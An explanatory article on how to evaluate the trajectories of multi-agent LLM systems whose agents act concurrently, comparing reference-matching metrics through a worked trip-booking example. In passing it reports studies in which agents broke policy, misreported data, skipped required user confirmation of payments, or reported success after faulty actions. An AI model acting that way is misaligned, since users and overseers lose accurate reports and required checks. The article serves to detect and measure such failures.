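# Trajectory evaluation for multi-agent LLM systems whose agents act concurrently and asynchronously

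## Trajectories, references and concurrent agents

Trajectory evaluation tests AI agents on the steps they take as well as the results they reach. Typically, a developer describes an acceptable run in advance, then compares each new run with that description. This is fairly simple for a single agent that takes one step at a time, because the run and the description are both lists of steps. It is harder when several agents work at the same time, because the order of their steps varies between runs even when nothing has gone wrong.

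### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with a set of tools, such as a web search or a booking system. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, which names the tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the call and appends the result to the text the model reads next. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, for example, documents a feature that lets one model direct several agents. Any agent can call a function that the developer has defined, but the developer's application has to execute the call and return the output.

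In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat tool calls as the only way an agent can observe or change anything outside its own context (the accumulated text of instructions, calls and results). A read action only looks at the environment, and a write action changes it. In their account, the value a read returns stays unaltered in the agent's context, and the agent keeps reasoning from it even if someone else changes the real value a second later. For example, an agent that has seen a seat on sale for 500 euros will keep planning around that price until it looks again or receives a correction.

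The trajectory of a run is its actions, messages and tool results, from the task to the final state. Each recorded item, together with the agent that produced it, is an event. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" to mean the complete record of one attempt at a task, and distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the agent announcing a successful booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) defines a trajectory more narrowly, as a sequential log of events. This works for one agent, but a sequential log of several agents has to put their events in a single order, whether or not that order meant anything.

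### Agents in turn and agents at once

In a multi-agent run, an orchestrator divides a task among subagents, which carry out their parts and report back. Vendors and researchers also call the orchestrator the "main agent", "root agent" or "coordinator". A handoff passes control or results from one agent to another. Under the definition in *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, the orchestrator creates its subagents and chooses their roles, models and tools during the run. Someone writing a reference ahead of time may therefore not know how many agents there will be.

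The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which one agent finishes and passes on its result before the next begins. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists this pattern and a parallel one, in which several subagents investigate different areas at the same time and Claude combines their findings. The parallel pattern works best when the investigations don't depend on each other.

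Agents that work simultaneously produce concurrent events. Two events are concurrent when neither could have influenced the other, even if they happen at different times. For example, a hotel search three seconds after a flight search is concurrent with it if nothing from the flight search could have reached the hotel agent in between. Identifying concurrent events from a log requires partial orders, which fix the order of some pairs of events and leave other pairs unordered. The log records only one interleaving, which is one of many possible orders of the agents' events, and which one it records can depend on something as minor as how fast a website responded.

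Execution is asynchronous when an agent keeps working while other agents' results are pending, and those results arrive at unpredictable times. Agents can also work concurrently without being asynchronous. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the company's coding agent Codex starts several subagents in parallel but waits for all the requested results before giving a consolidated answer. Claude Code supports both synchronous and asynchronous execution. A foreground subagent blocks the main conversation until it finishes. A background subagent runs alongside the conversation, and its result reaches the main agent as a notification in a later turn, when the main agent may have moved on to other work.

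Parallel subagents are now a default setting in widely available products. In Claude Code, subagents that Claude starts from the main conversation run in the background by default, and the software refuses to start another once 20 are running. OpenAI's Agents API allows six at a time by default, not counting the coordinator, and they all share the coordinator's file system. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists up to 100 subagents for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 for K2.6. These are maximums reported by the company, so they are weak evidence of typical use. OpenAI recommends three subagents for most workloads on the multi-agent feature of its Responses API.

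OpenAI warns that in its Agents API, a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task, and the live event stream is not a full transcript. To get the whole trajectory, an evaluator has to retrieve the subagents' saved histories and combine them.

### What a reference trajectory is for

A reference trajectory is a description of acceptable behaviour on a task, which an evaluator compares with a run. It is often a list of expected tool calls. With LangChain's agentevals package, for example, a developer can hard-code such a list and compare the run with it step by step. The description could also be a set of rules, a graph of which steps depend on which, or a written policy.

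The simplest use of a reference trajectory is in regression testing, which checks that an agent still does what it used to do. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for its Agent Development Kit, uses the example of a refund agent that should check the order, verify that the customer is eligible and then refund the money. Suppose a developer rewords the prompt and the agent stops verifying eligibility. Eligible customers still get refunds, so the final answers may look fine on most test cases, but the trajectories no longer match the reference. Google's *Evaluation Criteria* also recommends comparing tool calls for predefined workflows and for tasks where a slight deviation in parameters or order can change the outcome. Anthropic wants regression suites to pass nearly 100% of the time, which requires a reliable reference as well as a reliable agent. If good runs sometimes fail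 the comparison, developers will struggle to tell real regressions from noise.

A second use is diagnosis. An outcome check shows that a run failed, and the trajectory helps the developer locate the mistake. OpenAI argues for grading traces on these grounds, saying that they help developers understand why an agent succeeds or fails better than black-box tests do. With several agents, the developer also needs to know which one made the mistake. If the customer gets a flight on the wrong day, the flight agent may have misread its instructions, or the orchestrator may have given it the wrong date.

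Organisations also care whether the agent followed the rules on its way to the result. Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Among the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, they found that between 27% and 78% contained a violation, meaning that the agent had broken a policy, misreported data or ignored something the customer asked for. Their reference was the company's written policy, the data the agent had seen and the customer's requests. The exact figures deserve some caution, because GPT-5 was the judge, including of its own runs, and the manual analysis of 131 cases also found flaws in the benchmark. Even 27% is a large share, however. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, apply the idea to governance. They assess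 whole trajectories of agentic and multi-agent systems and map the results to requirements such as those of the EU AI Act. In their scheme, an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more puts the safety score in the lowest band, regardless of how well the system did otherwise. They have not yet validated the framework across real deployments.

References also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, generate verified tool-call trajectories so that the reward has something reliable to rest on. The reward in *AgentLTL* (2026) is a weighted sum:

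$$R = w_C C + w_A A + w_D R_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $C$ measures compliance with explicit rules of procedure, $A$ measures the correctness of the answer, $R_{\text{dist}}$ rewards closeness to a "gold" trace of tool calls, and the $w$ terms are weights. A bad reference probably does more damage in a reward than in a test, because a reward that penalizes a valid order of steps trains the model to avoid that order, while a test that does so only produces a wrong score.

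A standing objection to references is that they reject good behaviour their authors didn't think of. Anthropic lists brittleness to valid variations as a weakness of code-based checks. It describes a flight-booking task on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the user. A human reviewer can debate a case like that, but variation in the order of concurrent steps is much more mundane and occurs all the time.

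### The running example

One small task is enough to show the difficulties. An orchestrator O receives a request for a trip and delegates it, the flight to agent F and the hotel to agent H. Each subagent searches and then books, and O sends the customer an itinerary once both bookings exist. (A task this small would suit a single agent, by OpenAI's own guidance. It is small so that a reader can check every claim about it by hand.)

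| Event | Agent | Action | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | O | delegates the flight and the hotel | nothing |
| f1 | F | searches for flights | d |
| f2 | F | books a flight | f1 |
| h1 | H | searches for hotels | d |
| h2 | H | books a room | h1 |
| s | O | sends the itinerary | f2 and h2 |

Each event here stands for a call together with its result, and the table leaves out the reports that F and H make to O. The search has to come before the booking because the booking call needs a hotel identifier, which an earlier call returns and a user is unlikely to know. Xu and colleagues point this out about their own hotel tools.

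A developer who pictures F and H taking turns will write the naive reference, `d f1 f2 h1 h2 s`. This order satisfies the table, but so do five others. The four middle events can occur in any order that keeps each agent's search before its booking. Each valid order corresponds to a choice of which two of the four positions go to F, so there are $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ of them. The number grows quickly with the number of steps. Two agents with ten steps each can interleave in $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ ways, even when each agent's own steps have a fixed order.

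Four runs of this task differ from the naive reference, each for its own reason.

**Run 1** is `d h1 f1 h2 f2 s`. The hotel agent happened to be quicker at both steps. Every condition in the table's last column holds, so the run is valid.

**Run 2** is `d f1 h1 h2 s f2`. O wrongly sends the itinerary before F has booked the flight. The customer finds out about the mistake only if the seat is taken before F books it. Otherwise, the final state is the same as in run 1, with a flight and a room booked and an itinerary in the customer's inbox.

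**Run 3** has the same order as run 1, `d h1 f1 h2 f2 s`, but now F and H share one budget of 1,000 euros. Each agent reads the balance during its search, sees the full amount, and books something that seems to fit the budget. F spends 500 euros and H spends 600, which is 100 too much. If F had started after H finished, it would have seen 400 euros left, and if H had started after F finished, it would have seen 500. Each agent acted reasonably given the balance it had read. Lyu and colleagues measured a failure of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is software for running applications across many machines), where one agent was replacing a faulty version of some software while another copied the faulty version into a new deployment. Both reported success. OpenAI advises using one agent where several would contend over the same changeable resource, and Anthropic tells users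 of its agent teams to give each member different files, but a shared budget is easier to overlook than a shared file.

**Run 4** starts like run 1. F and H have both booked, and O has drafted the itinerary but not yet sent it, when H reports that the hotel has lost the room. The draft was correct when O wrote it, but now O has to get another room and update the itinerary before sending it. O should leave the flight alone, because rebooking a good seat would also be a mistake. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such late reports.

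## Comparing a run with one fixed sequence

*DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents stage by stage, points out that most trajectory evaluators compare a run with a single list of tool calls. Such a list is easy to write, and checking a run against it doesn't take a second language model. But when agents act concurrently, the usual metrics either enforce the list's order and reject good runs or ignore the order and accept bad ones.

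### The standard metrics

Let $R = (r_1, \dots, r_m)$ be the reference and $A = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ the actions of the run. Let $c_R(x)$ and $c_A(x)$ be the number of times that an action $x$ occurs in each. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes five ways of comparing the two:

- Exact match is 1 if $n = m$ and $a_i = r_i$ for every $i$, and otherwise 0.
- In-order match is 1 if the reference is a subsequence of the run. That is, there are positions $i_1 < \dots < i_m$ such that $a_{i_j} = r_j$ for every $j$. The run may have extra actions in between.
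- Any-order match is 1 if $c_A(x) \ge c_R(x)$ for every action $x$. Again, extra actions do no harm.
- Precision is the share of the run's actions that also appear in the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference's actions that also appear in the run.

As formulas, the last two are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_x \min(c_A(x), c_R(x))}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_x \min(c_A(x), c_R(x))}{m}.$$

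Google Cloud's wording doesn't specify how to count repeated calls. The formulas follow Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, where a repeated call counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference has one search and the agent searches five times, the agent gets credit for one.

The three kinds of match are close to an industry standard. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, AWS's *Dataset evaluations* and Google's Agent Development Kit all include them. Google's kit uses exact match by default.

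A sixth metric gives partial credit for order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences is the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If $L(i,j)$ is the length of the LCS of the first $i$ actions of the run and the first $j$ of the reference, then $L$ is 0 when $i$ or $j$ is 0, and otherwise

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } a_i = r_j, \\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

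A program can fill in this table in about $mn$ steps, which takes little time for runs of ordinary length. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a paper on agents that follow prescribed workflows, divides the LCS by the length of the reference, giving $L(n,m)/m$. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the length of the longer sequence. Pydantic divides it by each length separately and takes the harmonic mean (the F1 score), and confusingly calls this graded score "in_order".

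A run that passes exact match also passes in-order match, and a run that passes in-order match also passes any-order match. In-order match is 1 exactly when the longest common subsequence (LCS) covers the whole reference, and any-order match is 1 exactly when recall is 1. In-order match allows extra actions but not reordering. It therefore gives the same result as exact match when a run has no extra actions, and it fails a run whose agents take the right actions in a different order.

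LangChain's agentevals package has four modes, which correspond to the metrics as follows.

| agentevals mode | A run passes if it has | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|
| strict | the same calls in the same order | exact match |
| unordered | the same calls in any order, with no extras | precision and recall both 1 |
| superset | all the reference's calls, with extras allowed | any-order match |
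| subset | no calls beyond those in the reference | precision 1 |

No mode corresponds to in-order match. Google's "any-order" match is the superset mode, not the unordered one, so the names are easy to mix up. Strict mode compares runs message by message, ignoring wording, so the result also depends on whether an agent issues two calls in one message or in two.

These comparisons all require a rule for when two calls are the same. By default, LangChain's *AgentEvals* requires the same tool with identical arguments, so "SF" doesn't match "San Francisco". A developer can relax this for each tool or ignore arguments entirely. Under exact matching, if the reference contains the identifier of one hotel room, a run that books an equally good room will fail. Microsoft's references list tool names and, optionally, parameters. They have no field for the agent that should make each call.

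### Scoring the trip

The naive reference for the running example was `d f1 f2 h1 h2 s`. Run 1 is `d h1 f1 h2 f2 s`, and run 2 is `d f1 h1 h2 s f2`, in which the itinerary goes out too early. The scores below count each event as a distinct action.

| Metric | Run 1 (valid) | Run 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
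| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| LCS ÷ reference length | 4/6 | 5/6 |

The first five metrics give the two runs the same score. LCS gives them different scores but ranks the wrong run higher. One longest common subsequence is `d f1 f2 s` for run 1 and `d f1 h1 h2 s` for run 2. The reference and both runs each have six events, so all three versions of the score agree, and the choice of denominator doesn't cause the wrong ranking.

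The reversal happens because LCS counts displaced actions, whether or not their order matters. When two sequences contain the same distinct actions, their length minus the LCS length is the smallest number of actions that have to move to turn one into the other. Run 1 differs from the reference by two harmless moves. Run 2 differs by only one, but that move, of `f2` to the end, breaks a real constraint.

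No pass mark accepts all six valid orders and rejects run 2, which scores 5/6. Of the valid orders, one scores 6/6, three score 5/6 and two score 4/6. A pass mark above 5/6 would reject run 2 along with five of the valid orders, and accepting every valid order requires a pass mark of 4/6 or lower, which run 2 also meets. If the six orders were equally likely, valid runs would average about 0.81, slightly less than run 2's 0.83.

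Ouajdi and colleagues also report a prefix match, which measures how much of the reference a run reproduces before its first deviation, giving more weight to earlier steps. This measure has the same problem here. Run 1 deviates after one event and run 2 after two, so with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, they would score about 0.41 and 0.61 respectively.

Comparing only tool names can hide the difference between the two runs. If both subagents use general tools called `search` and `book`, the middle of the reference is `search`, `book`, `search`, `book`, and both runs have an LCS score of 5/6.

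Run 3, in which the subagents overspend, has the same actions in the same order as run 1, so the two get identical scores on any metric based only on actions and their order, including every metric in the table. Comparing the actions' arguments wouldn't reliably catch the mistake either, because each purchase is acceptable on its own and only the total is wrong. Run 3 would fail to match a reference that named a cheaper room, but so would good runs that booked other rooms.

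In run 4, the hotel loses the room after the booking, and the correct response takes extra steps. If H searches and books again before O sends the itinerary, the run has eight actions, six of which match the reference, so precision falls to 0.75. If O ignores the news and sends the outdated itinerary, precision is 1.

### Counting the valid orders

An evaluator can instead list every valid order and accept a run that matches any of them. This works for the trip's six orders, since run 1 matches one of them and run 2 doesn't. But the list soon gets too long as the number of agents grows.

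Suppose that $k$ agents work independently and that agent $i$ performs $n_i$ distinct actions in a fixed order. Altogether there are $N = n_1 + \dots + n_k$ actions, which could appear in $N!$ orders if nothing constrained them. Now take one of these orders and look only at the positions that agent $i$'s actions occupy. Its actions could fill those positions in $n_i!$ ways, and only one of them is the agent's own order. The same is true for each of the other agents, so only one in every $n_1!\, n_2! \cdots n_k!$ orders is valid. The number of interleavings is therefore

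$$\frac{(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k)!}{n_1!\; n_2! \cdots n_k!}.$$

| Agents | Actions each | Interleavings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 34,650 |
| 4 | 4 | 63,063,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 305,540,235,000 |

If six subagents, the default limit in OpenAI's Agents API, each take four actions, those actions can interleave in about 3.2 quadrillion ways. There are fewer possible sequences if some agents have to wait for others, but usually still far too many to list.

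Using a collection of successful runs as references doesn't solve the problem, because even thousands of runs would cover only a tiny part of the possible orders. An order missing from the collection might be wrong, or it might not have come up yet. The mix of orders also changes when a website gets slower or a developer switches to a faster model, so a test could start failing even though the quality of the agents' work hasn't changed. Retries add more possible orders, since a second hotel search is another action that can fall at different points among the other agents' actions.

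A program could generate the list, but a developer would first have to specify which actions must come before which others. Checking a run directly against those constraints is much simpler and requires no list. Run 1 satisfies all the constraints in the trip's table, and run 2 breaks the one that puts `f2` before `s`.

### What a metric loses by ignoring order

The other obvious response is to stop checking the order, which makes sense when the actions are independent. LangChain gives the example of an agent that looks up the weather and the events in a city, and Google suggests any-order match for an agent that issues five search queries.

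Metrics that ignore order are too lenient for the trip. The environment enforces the constraints on delegating, searching and booking, but it doesn't stop O from sending the itinerary before both bookings are made. After `d`, F's two actions, H's two actions and O's one remaining action can therefore interleave in $5!/(2!\,2!\,1!) = 30$ ways. The itinerary comes last in only six of these. In the other 24, O sends it while at least one booking is missing, but all 30 get full marks on any-order match, precision and recall.

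A constraint on order is easy to overlook. LangChain's documentation for the unordered mode uses the example of an agent that looks up company policy at some point before authorizing money for a pizza party. If the authorization is itself a tool call, unordered mode would also pass an agent that authorized the money first and read the policy afterwards. The agent can look up the policy early or late, as long as it does so before the authorization, but a metric that ignores order can't check that requirement.

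### Sets and chains in TRAJECT-Bench

A more careful approach is to enforce the order only on tasks that need it. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,228 tools from ten domains, has two kinds of task. In the parallel tasks, the calls don't depend on each other, and the reference is an unordered set. In the sequential tasks, later calls use the output of earlier ones. For instance, an agent might find a city, then a hotel in that city, then the hotel's details.

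Their exact match compares the names of the tools and leaves parameters to a separate metric. Their "inclusion" metric is recall, the proportion of the reference's tools that the agent used. These are some of their exact-match scores when each model could choose among the tools of the relevant domain:

| Model | Simple parallel | Sequential | Hard parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.807 | 0.442 |
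| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.445 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.583 | 0.135 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.321 |

Nine of the ten models did better on simple parallel tasks than on sequential ones, with Kimi K2 as the narrow exception. He and colleagues take this as a sign that dependencies and ordering make tasks harder. Vague requests did much more damage than dependencies, however. Longer tasks were also harder, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. (All of these models are now old, so the scores say little about what current ones can do.)

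Judging by the inclusion scores, few of the sequential failures were purely about order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.821 for inclusion on those tasks and 0.807 for exact match. A run with all the right tools in the wrong order scores 1 for inclusion and 0 for exact match. If inclusion is an average over tasks, such runs can make up at most 1.4% of tasks, the difference between the two scores. For Claude 3.7, the limit is about 14%. For Gemini, the stronger model, at least, the main difficulty was choosing the tools. That is probably less true of concurrent agents, because the order of their calls also depends on timing that no single agent controls.

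The trip fits neither kind of reference, because it consists of two parallel chains with a shared beginning and end. If the reference were a set, run 2 would pass, and if it were a chain, run 1 would fail. He and colleagues left structures more complex than chains to future work.

*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well agreement with a reference trajectory predicts success. Its 349 tasks involve analysing maps and other spatial data, and the reference trajectories average 11.7 calls. The benchmark checks both the trajectory and the final output file. Across six models, closeness to the reference correlated almost perfectly with task success (r = 0.99), but the agents covered 68–83% of the reference operations while solving only 12–33% of the tasks. Closeness to a reference may therefore be good enough to rank models, although six models is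 a small sample. It is a much worse guide to whether a particular run succeeded, which developers need to know when debugging. Pothuri and colleagues also accept that valid trajectories can differ in the order of independent steps, and leave the definition of equivalent trajectories to later work.

Some researchers have stopped matching trajectories for this reason. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, uses an LLM judge to decide whether the agent's trajectory satisfied the request. The judge is shown a reference trajectory, but only as one possible solution. The paper says exact matching may underestimate success when an agent uses an equivalent tool or a different valid order.

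### When a fixed sequence is the right reference

Comparing a run with a fixed sequence is fast, costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time. Pydantic describes its checks as cheap enough to run on every case in every experiment, which isn't usually true of an LLM judge. Failures are also easy to explain, because the evaluator can report the missing or unexpected call. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* uses an LLM judge, but gives it three small functions, for exact, in-order and any-order matching, to make its scores more consistent.

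Sometimes the order is part of the task. LangChain recommends strict mode when an agent must look up the company's policy before requesting vacation time for an employee. An agent that makes the request first has broken the procedure, even if the policy would have allowed the request. Giving it partial credit for calling the right tools would hide the error the test is meant to catch. In-order match is often a better choice than strict mode for such procedures because it allows a harmless extra lookup.

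The naive reference would be correct if H needed the arrival time of the booked flight before it could search for a hotel. Then `f2` would have to come before `h1`, `d f1 f2 h1 h2 s` would be the only valid order, and exact match would correctly reject run 1. A fixed sequence is suitable when the dependencies between steps allow only one order. The number of agents matters only because separate agents often have independent steps.

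A developer can also make the order predictable by forcing the subagents to take turns during tests. One list then describes every good run, which is convenient for checking prompts and tool descriptions. However, these tests don't cover concurrency, so they can't catch mistakes like the overspending in run 3, which could still happen if the agents work simultaneously in production.

Fixed sequences can still be useful for parts of a concurrent run. F must search before it books, regardless of when the other agents act, so an evaluator can compare each agent's own steps with a short fixed sequence. The remaining constraints are between agents, such as the rule that O must wait for both bookings.

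## Scoring handoffs and individual agents in a chain

In a chain of agents, the trajectory records which agent took each action, when control passed to another agent, and what each agent told the next. An evaluator can therefore score handoffs separately from tool calls, and each agent separately from the others. Scoring agents separately is difficult because an agent can do its own part well and still produce a wrong result if an earlier agent gave it a wrong one.

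### How errors travel along a chain

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how hard it becomes to spot an error as it moves down a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes growth rates from them, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the researcher's output, then asked GPT-4o, which didn't have the correct values, to flag suspicious claims after each stage. It caught 72.0% of the errors after the researcher, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. In one example, the analyst turns a false cost figure for Boeing into a growth rate of 8.3%, which the writer plausibly attributes to supply-chain disruptions.

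In another experiment, Singh and Pawar compared the figures with known values after every handoff, and 16.2% of the errors survived to the final report. When they ran the same check only at the end of the chain, 58.4% survived. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the checks between agents passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check could only report errors.

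Natural errors also tend to enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, including 88 in which human annotators had already labelled the decisive mistake. In those 88 runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and in 37 it entered before the labelled step. In ten runs, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or different task, so the team's members could work flawlessly and still answer the wrong question. Claude did the study's annotation and no human check of the records is reported, so the exact counts are uncertain. *AgentEval* (2026), which is unrelated to LangChain's agentevals package, also found that 63% of failures at individual steps came from errors further upstream.

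One way to account for this is to subtract the inherited part of an agent's failure. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compare a faulty run with a reference run of the same task. If $\Delta h_v$ is the decline in how well agent $v$ did its job, the agent's own share is

$$r_v = \max\Big(0,\; \Delta h_v - \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Big),$$

where the sum covers the agents that feed into $v$, and the weights $w_{vu}$ estimate how strongly a decline in $u$ carries over to $v$. An agent that did badly only because of its input scores close to zero. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it, this method succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at each agent's own decline. However, the weights have to come from earlier pairs of runs with the same workflow, which an orchestrator that invents its subagents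 during the run doesn't provide.

### Agent match in Agent WARPP

The scores in common use are simpler. *Agent WARPP* evaluates a customer-service system in which an orchestrator identifies the customer's request, an authenticator verifies the customer's identity, and a fulfilment agent carries out the request. Its "agent match" score is the percentage of the reference's agent transitions (pairs of consecutive agents) that also appear in the run. The score has an unordered version and an ordered version, which also requires the transitions to appear in the reference's order.

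The paper defines agent match in words only and leaves it out of the results tables, so readers can't tell from them how well it works. On hospital payments, the most complex task, a version of the system without personalization reproduced the exact sequence of agents and tool calls in only 16% of runs, even though the LCS covered 93% of the reference's tool calls. Agent match would have shown whether faulty handoffs contributed to this gap.

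The full system also runs two agents in parallel, so it isn't a pure chain. The orchestrator starts the authenticator, which verifies the customer's identity, and a fourth agent, which tailors the instructions to that customer. The fulfilment agent waits for both to finish. A single sequence of transitions can't represent the orchestrator handing control to two agents at the same time.

### The Agentic Success Rate

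Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, take the same idea further and test it on payments. Let $E$ be the expected sequence of agents and $O$ the observed one, and let $B_E$ and $B_O$ be their transitions, with repeats counted. The sequence A, B, C, for instance, has the transitions A→B and B→C. Then

$$\text{TR} = \frac{|B_E \cap B_O|}{|B_E|}, \qquad \text{TP} = \frac{|B_E \cap B_O|}{|B_O|}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TR} \cdot \text{TP}}{\text{TR} + \text{TP}}.$$

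Transition recall (TR) falls when agents skip an expected handoff, and transition precision (TP) falls when they add an unexpected one. The Agentic Success Rate (ASR) is the harmonic mean of the two.

They applied it to a simulated payment system from *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026). An entry agent receives the request, a supervisor chooses a workflow, a routing agent starts it, and a summary agent reports what happened. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 requests, five times each, or 90,000 runs in total.

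The expected path for a payment has ten transitions, including two that go to the entry agent and back so that the user can explicitly confirm the payment. When the request was as direct as "Process my payment", ten of the models sometimes skipped this detour. Task success didn't fall, because the payment still went through. The older handoff score didn't fall either, because Chua and colleagues count only the handoffs from the entry agent to the supervisor and from the supervisor to the workflow. The ASR, however, falls to 88.9% for a shortened run, because all eight of its transitions belong to the expected path (precision is 1) but two expected transitions are missing (recall is 8/10).

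These omissions were rare in the stronger models, although Huang and colleagues call them systematic. GPT-4.1 had perfect task success and handoff scores on payments, with an average ASR of 99.96%. Each shortened run loses 11.1 points, so the 0.04-point shortfall means that about 0.4% of runs were shortened, or four or five out of 1,250. A payment company would want to know about even a few unconfirmed payments, but they are easy to miss in an average of 99.96%. Reporting the number of runs below 100% would be more useful.

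The team also used the score to guide repairs to the system. After they rewrote prompts and added fixed routing rules, task success on payments rose from 4% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't clear how much the ASR contributed, because the 4% success rate alone showed that something was wrong, and the study didn't compare these repairs with repairs made without the ASR.

A more basic weakness is that the ASR compares collections of pairs, not whole sequences. Suppose that orchestrator A must ask agent B to verify a customer's eligibility before asking agent C to pay a refund. The correct sequence is A, B, A, C, A. If A asks for the refund before the verification, the sequence is A, C, A, B, A. Both sequences contain the transitions A→B, B→A, A→C and C→A, so both get an ASR of 100%. This limitation is serious because subagents usually report back to an orchestrator.

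### One reference sequence per agent

Another approach is to give each agent its own reference. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for two agents in a simulated kitchen adapted from the video game Overcooked. Only one agent knows the recipe, and each has equipment that the other can't reach, so they have to talk and pass ingredients across a counter. The benchmark has 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty.

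The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) compares one agent's $n$ actions with a reference of $m$ actions:

$$\text{TES} = \max_{\text{references}} \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m + \beta^2 n}.$$

$D$ is the number of reference actions that the agent performed in order before the first one it missed. With $\beta = 1$, the fraction is the harmonic mean of $D/m$ and $D/n$, so it rewards progress and penalizes wasted actions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 0.95$, which gives the length of the run slightly less weight than the length of the reference. If a task has several references, the best match counts.

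$D$ is stricter than the LCS. In an example from the paper, the agent should pick up tofu, put it on a chopping board, cut it, pick up the pieces and place them on the counter. It does the first three steps correctly, then picks up an egg instead and places it on the counter. The last action still looks right in the log, where the call is only "place object on counter". An LCS-based score gives the agent 0.8, while TES gives it 0.6. However, one early difference, even a harmless one, cancels the credit for everything after it, so the list of references has to be fairly complete.

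Averaging TES over the agents gives a progress score for the team, which is informative even when every run fails. At the third level of difficulty, five of the ten models never completed a task, but their progress scores ranged from 9% to 36%. TES can also be used to check whether a particular action helped, because the score rises if and only if the action extends the match. The researchers tested both the actions that one agent requested and the actions that the other took in response. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at making the right request. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may not share this weakness.

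With a separate reference for each agent, the evaluator also doesn't have to list interleavings, although each agent may still have several valid ways to do its part. Sun, Zhang and colleagues could list these ways for their recipes but acknowledge that doing so would be difficult in more complex environments.

### Scoring the trip with these metrics

If consecutive actions by the same agent count as one turn, the naive reference for the trip, `d f1 f2 h1 h2 s`, passes through agents O, F, H, O. Its transitions are O→F, F→H and H→O. Run 1, which is valid, passes through O, H, F, H, F, O and shares only F→H with the reference. Run 2, in which O sends the itinerary too early, passes through O, F, H, O, F and contains all three reference transitions, plus a second O→F.

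| Score | Run 1 (valid) | Run 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent match, ordered or unordered | 1/3 | 1 |
| Transition recall | 1/3 | 1 |
| Transition precision | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| Agentic Success Rate | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| TES of each agent | 1 | 1 |

The transition scores rank the two runs in the wrong order, by a much larger margin than LCS did. An equally valid run in which H finishes before F starts, `d h1 h2 f1 f2 s`, scores even lower, with an ASR of 0. F and H never hand anything to each other in these runs. F→H in the log means only that H acted after F. Both agents have control at the same time, so neighbouring entries in the log needn't be handoffs.

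An evaluator could instead use the messages between agents to count only real handoffs. O delegates to F and H, and each reports back, making four handoffs. Run 1 has all four and would get full marks. Run 2 would too if F still reports after booking, even though its report would arrive after the itinerary had gone out.

The individual references are `d s` for O, `f1 f2` for F and `h1 h2` for H. In run 2, each agent matches its own reference, so all three get perfect scores even though O should have waited for F. All 24 orders in which O sends the itinerary too early also get perfect scores, as does run 3, where F and H overspend.

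In run 4, TES has the same flaw as precision. If H correctly replaces the lost room, H's score drops to 0.68 unless the developer has written another reference for this situation. But if O ignores the news, all three agents score 1.

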